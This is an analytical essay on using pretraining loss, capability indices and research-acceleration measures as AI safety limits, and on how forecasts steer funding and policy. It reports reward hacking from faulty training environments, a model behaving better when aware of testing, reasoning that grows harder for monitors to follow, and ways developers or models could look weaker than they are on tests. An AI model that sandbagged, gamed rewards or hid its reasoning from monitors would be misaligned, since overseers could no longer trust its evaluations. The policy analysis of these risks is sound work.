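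Governments have so far played only a small part in using measures to decide when to slow down. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that discussing perplexity could help companies set the safety standards they had promised under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

### Why use prediction error?

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in a test text, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

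loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, about 2.2 here.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store a token in fewer bits if the model gave it a high probability. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. This is plausible because a model that predicts the next line of a program well must have learned something about what the program does.

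According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, loss also has practical advantages. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which some risky behavior may develop.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on text from its own codebase. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. The same code could be compressed into a file about 16% smaller with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-4o.

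Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be, which limits how useful the number is as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### A flat stretch, then a steep fall

Until early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain estimated this by fitting a line with a colleague at METR, and they left out the unreleased model.

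The date at which OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window depends heavily on which rate continues. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026:

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |

At the recent rate, companies would have until about February or March 2027 to agree on a limit.

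The flat stretch is the odder part of the curve. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was a far better model, yet its loss was hardly lower. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. OpenAI may also have reused base models, which would explain part of the flatness. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, as they would if both were built on the same pretrained model.

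The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that its test text is small. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss about 5% higher per token. This could hide real progress between those two models, but not in later comparisons that use the same tokenizer. The choice of text could also exaggerate the recent fall in loss, because a newer model may have seen more code like OpenAI's and would then predict it better without being more capable in general.

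Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in reply, provides a partial check. 机器之心 gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's, so percentage changes are a better comparison. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year up to April 2026 and at a rate of about 17% a year after that. OpenAI's fell by about 2% a year before its acceleration and about 17% a year from its starting level afterwards.

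The acceleration therefore looks real, since it appears at two companies with different tokenizers and data. But OpenAI's sevenfold figure probably reflects how little its loss had improved before 2026 more than its present speed, because Anthropic reached a similar pace with an acceleration of only about 2.5 times.

### What loss misses

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, first because it can't detect gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The last column below adds the public scores from Epoch AI.

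| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models don't overlap, so ranking o3 higher doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points on the AECI with almost no change in loss.

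Loss is a poor way to decide between models that are close. Among Anthropic's newest models, for example, an unreleased one from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). Loss is still informative about large differences, since the best of the unreleased models has both the lowest loss and the highest score, 186.3.

Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal, and he also wants limits based on other measurements. Kaplan's data show how much those other measurements would have to cover. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone might turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which a limit on loss wouldn't prevent.

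### Making a model look worse than it is

A company that wants to stay below a safety limit has a reason to make its models look weak. Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily do this if the measure were loss. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. These changes could raise the measured loss without necessarily weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss.

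Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any correct token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but a much smaller change could be enough to make a model look less advanced. If a developer made the correct token about 150 times less likely at one position in every hundred, the average loss would rise by 0.05. That would take a model from 0.68 to 0.73, setting it back by about four months of OpenAI's recent progress on this measure.

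Kaplan argues that a general capability index is harder to distort, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. This is convincing for released models, which customers and outsiders test themselves. It is less convincing for the unreleased models that companies use in their own research, because a company could get a low score by not trying hard on the tests. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it. Auditors who could read the training code and data would help with either measure.

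Even honest companies can't yet compare their losses. Claude 1, a modest model from 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, so a limit of 0.68, applied literally, would have forbidden it while permitting OpenAI's strongest model of November 2026. Davidmanheim attributes part of the difference to Anthropic's tokenizer, which splits each word into more tokens. If one company's model has a loss of 0.8 per token on a passage split into 100 tokens, and another's has a loss of 0.5 per token on the same passage split into 160, both losses total 80, so the models predict the passage equally well.

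A fairly simple solution to this problem is to add up the loss over a shared text and divide by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together the text. It would have to stay out of everyone's training data, and the third party would need access to pretrained models that companies don't release.

### Would a limit on pretraining make models less safe?

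Kaplan's third objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practices for rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training on it can teach a model to maximize its reward instead of doing what people want. Kaplan links some recent misbehavior by models to faulty environments.

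Anthropic supports this argument with automated tests of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behavior:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Larger models behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To test Kaplan's claim directly, Anthropic would have to compare a small model that had a lot of reinforcement learning with an equally capable large one that had less.

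However, OpenAI found that as its models' loss fell, they could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan acknowledges this danger and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. They may, but better monitors might not help if a model never writes down its reasoning.

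Progress can also build up while a limit is in place. Suppose companies keep to a limit for a year while their researchers make training 10× more efficient, Anson Ho's best guess for a normal year. When the limit ends, or if a thief takes the methods, someone could use the whole gain at once. Larsen and colleagues want limits on algorithmic research for this reason, but they still support the proposal without them. A delay gives people more time to prepare, and companies could lift the limit gradually.

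### How can a company tell that AI is speeding up its research?

Recursive self-improvement would first appear as faster research, so companies also try to measure AI research acceleration. Anthropic fits a trend line to its earlier models' AECI scores and checks how far above it new models score. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above. If the normal pace is 14 points a year, as it is for the public index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

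A model can be ahead of schedule for reasons unrelated to AI research assistance. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of larger models, so a bigger training run could explain at least some of its lead. The uncertainty in each score also delays the warning. A 90% interval on the public index typically extends about 3 points either way. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, new models would take about two and a half months to get 3 points above the old trend. With a 1.3-fold speed-up, they would take more than eight months, so the test could easily miss a small acceleration for most of a year.

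Another problem is that Anthropic's index, which agreed closely with Epoch's until early 2025, has since diverged from it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, Anthropic's models gained 29 points on the AECI and 21 on Epoch's public index, so the same progress looks 1.4 times as large on Anthropic's scale. The company may have improved most on abilities that its own tests emphasize, or the two indices may space high scores differently. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the individual results.

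Other measures count activity. OpenAI publishes counts of how much its staff use agents, how much code the agents write and how many experiments they run. Anthropic's measure of code shipped, which rose eightfold, is another example. These counts respond quickly, but it is hard to work out from them how much faster research is going.

Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to do this in a post whose conclusions other METR staff dispute. The answer depends on how well coding can substitute for other work. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time. If the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double research speed, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. If extra code can partly replace other work, then in a standard economic formula with equal weights, 8× as much code gives

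8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times as much research. But if much of the new code tests ideas that turn out not to work, the gain could be much smaller. An eightfold increase in code is therefore consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling.

Companies also survey their employees. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

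Google reported no significant speed-up. It may have gained less from AI than Anthropic, or it may have measured progress in a way that couldn't detect a modest gain. The companies don't publish comparable data, so readers can't tell from their reports which explanation is right.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the most thorough outside assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

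METR compared how fast the AECI rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic was making almost two ordinary years' progress per year. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The result fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

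The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that a previous figure in one of Anthropic's reports was about 1.7. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, which one could argue from public models alone. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points on the AECI between August and November, as many as the Sonnet models gained in the eight months to February 2025. But there are only three of them, and Anthropic chose which ones to disclose.

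Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR is much less sure of its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which it calls a guess. It thinks other factors were probably more important in late 2025. News reports left out some of these qualifications. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion was only about how well models do well-specified tasks.

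Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check it. METR could still disclose that its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it published a table describing some of what it had to leave out. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

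A company can quickly change its mind about what is too sensitive to publish. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after the assessment, once OpenAI had released its own.

The assessment also tested whether a limit based on research acceleration could work, because Anthropic already has one in its safety rules. Such a limit won't reliably stop a company if the company and its evaluator can interpret it as differently as Anthropic and METR did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November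 and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", while Anthropic was telling investors that no existing model had.

### What a limit would need

Loss is the easiest of these measures to compare between companies, since it needs only a shared text and a standard unit. A capability index needs the same tests run under the same conditions. Anthropic's index doesn't meet that standard, because Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them. That difference in configuration could explain Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the AECI. Research acceleration is even harder to compare, because each company measures it against its own past. A company whose research was slow in 2024 would double its speed sooner than one that was already fast.

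Loss also gives the earliest warning about a particular model, because a developer can measure it before post-training begins. But it can't be used to predict when that model will become dangerous. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that progress on the ECI sped up much less than progress on OpenAI's loss, so the relation between the two isn't stable. It would be sensible to use loss to trigger tests. If a pretrained model reached an agreed loss, outsiders would have to test it before the company used it for research, and only the results of those tests could stop development.

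Kaplan's proposal is close to this. It keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how much people still take part in it. Using several measures makes manipulation harder, because a trick that raises a model's loss won't lower its capability score. But having several also gives companies more room to argue about which one counts, so the rule would have to specify in advance what happens when the measures conflict.

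A number is not much use as a limit unless someone outside the company can check it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside staff with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could test unreleased models, which matter most because companies can use them to speed up research before anyone else knows they exist. METR's experience suggests that evaluators also need the right to publish whether a company has crossed a limit, even if the evidence stays secret.

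Some proposals avoid measuring capability. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, including experiments as well as final training runs. To check such a cap, outsiders would need to know how a company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Anthropic's accounts combine research and serving customers in one expense, so public figures aren't enough. Larsen and colleagues also warn that a company could move its chips back to capability research as soon as the cap ended.

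A cooling-off period would be easier to check. Dario Amodei has suggested that after training a new frontier model, a company should wait some days before using it for capability research, so that evaluators have time to test it. A company could still hide when it finished training, but an evaluator working inside it would probably notice. Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The company set a minimum length for that delay and didn't need to agree with anyone on a score.

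## How do the measures steer researchers, funders and public attention?

Researchers and funders use measures of AI progress mainly to estimate how soon AI will reach some milestone, and they plan their work around the estimate. These estimates have moved by years within months, often because forecasters changed an assumption rather than because they had new measurements. Researchers explain their changes of mind in enough detail for readers to check how a measurement affected their views, but funders rarely do.

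### From a doubling time to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's time horizon and predicts when an "automated coder" could replace a company's whole programming staff. It then predicts a "superhuman AI researcher", which would also match the best human researcher at choosing research directions and experiments.

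The first step is simple if everything else stays the same. If the horizon is h hours now, must reach H hours and doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂(H / h) months

The forecaster also has to decide whether later doublings will be quicker. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think they eventually will, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The table assumes an 80% horizon of one hour today and a working year of 2,000 hours.

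| Doubling time | Horizon required | Wait if doublings take equally long | Wait if each is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months | 29 months |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 60 months | 38 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months | 27 months |

Kokotajlo switched from the top row's assumptions to the bottom row's in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New METR data supported the shorter doubling time. He lowered the requirement on his own judgment because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the full model, his median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

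Making each doubling 10% quicker takes 29 months off the top row, more than both of Kokotajlo's changes combined. Little data exists to settle this assumption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists it among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons, along with the question of what horizon an automated coder would need. In August the project therefore added two other inputs, the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

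The speed-up method also has a problem, because its forecast depends on how much AI speeds up programmers now, and estimates of that vary widely. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers 2× as fast, that the excess over 1× doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20× speed-up. On those assumptions, the excess would take 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. But a METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4×. Reaching 20× would take 33 months starting from 1.2×, and 13 months starting from 4×.

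Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three methods and, according to the update, the forecasters may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Most of the dates come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 row is based on the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

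| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026, two people using the same data and the same model still made forecasts four years apart. Forecasters can disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they expect the same benchmark scores, because one may think benchmarks reveal less about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this difference in how they interpret benchmarks as crucial to the disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose staff expect AGI later.

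The project also compares events with its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged, since weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75% from the start. The average also obscures how far the speed-up of AI research fell short, at only 17% of the predicted level.

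### The input that moved the dates most

Assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research have moved the project's dates more than the time horizon has. In December 2025, the project adopted a new model of automation that predicted smaller speed-ups before AI could do all the coding. The project moved its date for full coding automation from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mainly for that reason. The forecasters said the new modeling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

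In November 2026 the dates moved back, this time because of a measurement, METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused about 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the AI-driven speed-up is roughly

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In August, a speed-up this large by November had a less than 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's parameters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65% and call METR's report the biggest reason for the change.

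Keeping only the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7 gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report for themselves gave mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on recent evidence from one company. If AI caused 40% of the increase instead of 80%, the speed-up would be only about 1.4.

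In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. He also argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields, which is the usual reason people expect AGI to arrive late.

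Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now thinks it much more likely that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more likely that this will set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A doubling of speed is evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips already severely limits research, but a shortage could still do so later.

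### A forecast with a test attached

Forecasters seldom say in advance what result would change their minds, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did so shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. He expected the model to have a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours. He said that a result above 6 hours would mean progress was fast and likely to stay fast, while a result below the trend would be strong evidence against a speed-up.

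METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes about half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His probability for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. He thought the earlier date would probably require an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028. To reach that, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double every 170 days.

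The test could detect a big jump but not a small shortfall, and Greenblatt had said in advance that 2 hours and 3 hours would be hard to tell apart. One model can also be a poor sample of what a company can do. A reader suggested that OpenAI had aimed to make the model cheap to run rather than as impressive as possible.

Greenblatt reversed the change within months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives just under 30% for the same date. Several models had beaten his expectations, and AI had done much better than he predicted on large programming tasks that a computer can easily check. He had expected the horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times METR's figure, but it was about 20 times. A funder who had started a five-year programme based on his August estimate would have had to reconsider it within the year.

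### From a date to a budget

Forecasts affect what researchers work on, though the order of events can be misleading. The AI Futures Project's site lists a policy plan published in July 2026, proposals for American regulation published in August, and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The AI Futures Project was therefore already working on policy when METR's November estimate made the group's call for a pause more urgent.

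Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, is the clearest example of a philanthropic funder using the measures. In Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's AI governance grants, calls timelines "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking strategy. He adds that Epoch's reports often supply numbers for Coefficient Giving's own timelines analysis. The funder therefore consults the measurements before making some decisions, but Muehlhauser names no grant that a different number would have changed. His statement is also a testimonial for Epoch, which Coefficient Giving funds.

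Public computing schemes have larger budgets and a simpler argument, that universities can't afford the chips companies use. In the United States, Congress ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource in a law enacted in January 2021. Epoch AI was founded the following year, so its data can't have prompted the scheme, though the data could support it later. The task force that wrote the plan asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot in 2024.

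Britain's decisions about public computing followed its budget more closely than they followed any measurement of AI progress. In March 2023 the government promised £900 million for a supercomputer and an AI research facility. A new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, then promised five months later to expand public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. Companies' computing power grew throughout, so the case for public computing was getting stronger when the government shelved the projects. If frontier training compute kept growing 5× a year, it would grow about 3,000-fold in the five years that public computing grew 20-fold. That gap may justify public investment, but the government evidently didn't base the 20-fold target on it.

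### How the numbers reach governments

Most officials encounter these measures in summaries. The most prominent is the International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts with the backing of some thirty governments. Its 2026 edition combines the 5× growth in training compute with the 2–6× efficiency estimate. It also says that AI agents can reliably do programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That matches METR's 80% horizon at the time, a sensible choice for officials, who might take a 50% horizon of several hours to mean that agents can reliably do tasks of that length.

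However, a yearly report can't keep up with this measure. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon grows about sevenfold between editions. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% success, within weeks of the 2026 edition.

METR also submitted a *Response to Request for Information* (2025) for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, days before it published its time-horizon paper. The response said the horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, to over 30 minutes, and would reach a month within another five years. That projection is consistent with a doubling time of seven months. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 8.4 doublings from half an hour, which would take just under five years at that rate. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, it would take three years.

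The letter went further than the data when it predicted that AI would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts", because it didn't mention that the trend was for a 50% success rate. METR used the forecast to ask for better security at AI companies, standards for testing dangerous capabilities, and measurement of how far companies had automated their research. It also wanted the government to prepare to require reports on large training runs.

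The July 2025 plan included high-security data centers and government testing of frontier models, but no reporting rule for training runs. The White House had received more than 10,000 responses, so the overlap is weak evidence that METR's chart persuaded anyone.

### Does publishing the trend help the right people?

Some people in AI safety think charts like METR's do more harm than good. They argue that investors can act on the charts at once, while the public gains little because anyone who uses AI already has a rough idea of what it can do. The critics' best example is Sequoia, a large venture capital firm. Two of its partners wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They extended METR's trend and expected AI to manage tasks that would take a person a century by 2037.

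The critics also argue that a trend can become a target. Chipmakers treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a pace they had to match, and invested accordingly. The critics would rather evaluators measured things that help developers decide what to fix, such as whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning.

The main reply is that governments and citizens need the same facts as investors. AI companies have better data than METR publishes, so without public measurements, legislators would depend on what the companies chose to tell them. The timing also counts against the comparison with Moore's law, because Epoch estimates that the growth of time horizons sped up in October 2024, five months before METR published the chart.

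The chart could still have attracted money since then, and nobody has estimated how much. The critics are right that investors react faster than legislatures. But investors could also look at revenue figures and the models themselves, so governments would probably have lost more information than investors if the chart had been hidden.

Public attention also follows the numbers, but news coverage can misreport them. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later in January 2026, the Guardian and other newspapers exaggerated the change. They compared the old most likely year, 2027, with new medians, and some attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. A forecaster who thinks a long delay is possible will have a median later than the most likely year, so part of the reported change was a gap between the two that already existed before the revision.

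80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes another shift in opinion. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the career-advice group's podcast, recorded a video on why experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but by the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates. The article cites Anthropic's revenue, which was growing at an annualised 8,400% and at that rate would reach the size of the world economy in 2028. By the third quarter of 2026, the annualised rate had dropped below 400%.

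In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) shared the concern that followed METR's November report but thought some people were overreacting. He also asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### What is easy to score

Most of these changes of mind are based on results in software and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Automatic checking makes benchmarks cheap to run and reinforcement learning easier. Greenblatt adds that a model can use such checks while it works, trying again until its code passes. So the best-tracked tasks tend to be those where AI is advancing fastest. Greenblatt finds that taste and judgment improve substantially more slowly.

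Epoch's plans for 2026 had the same emphasis. It was developing two new benchmarks, one using open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can verify and the other using long software projects. It was only considering a larger programme of polls on how people use AI.

Predictions about social effects are harder to score. *AI 2027* predicted how much the public would think about AI, and tracked it with a single survey. By August 2026, this prediction was the project's biggest miss. The survey showed no change over the year, but the forecasters thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong question.
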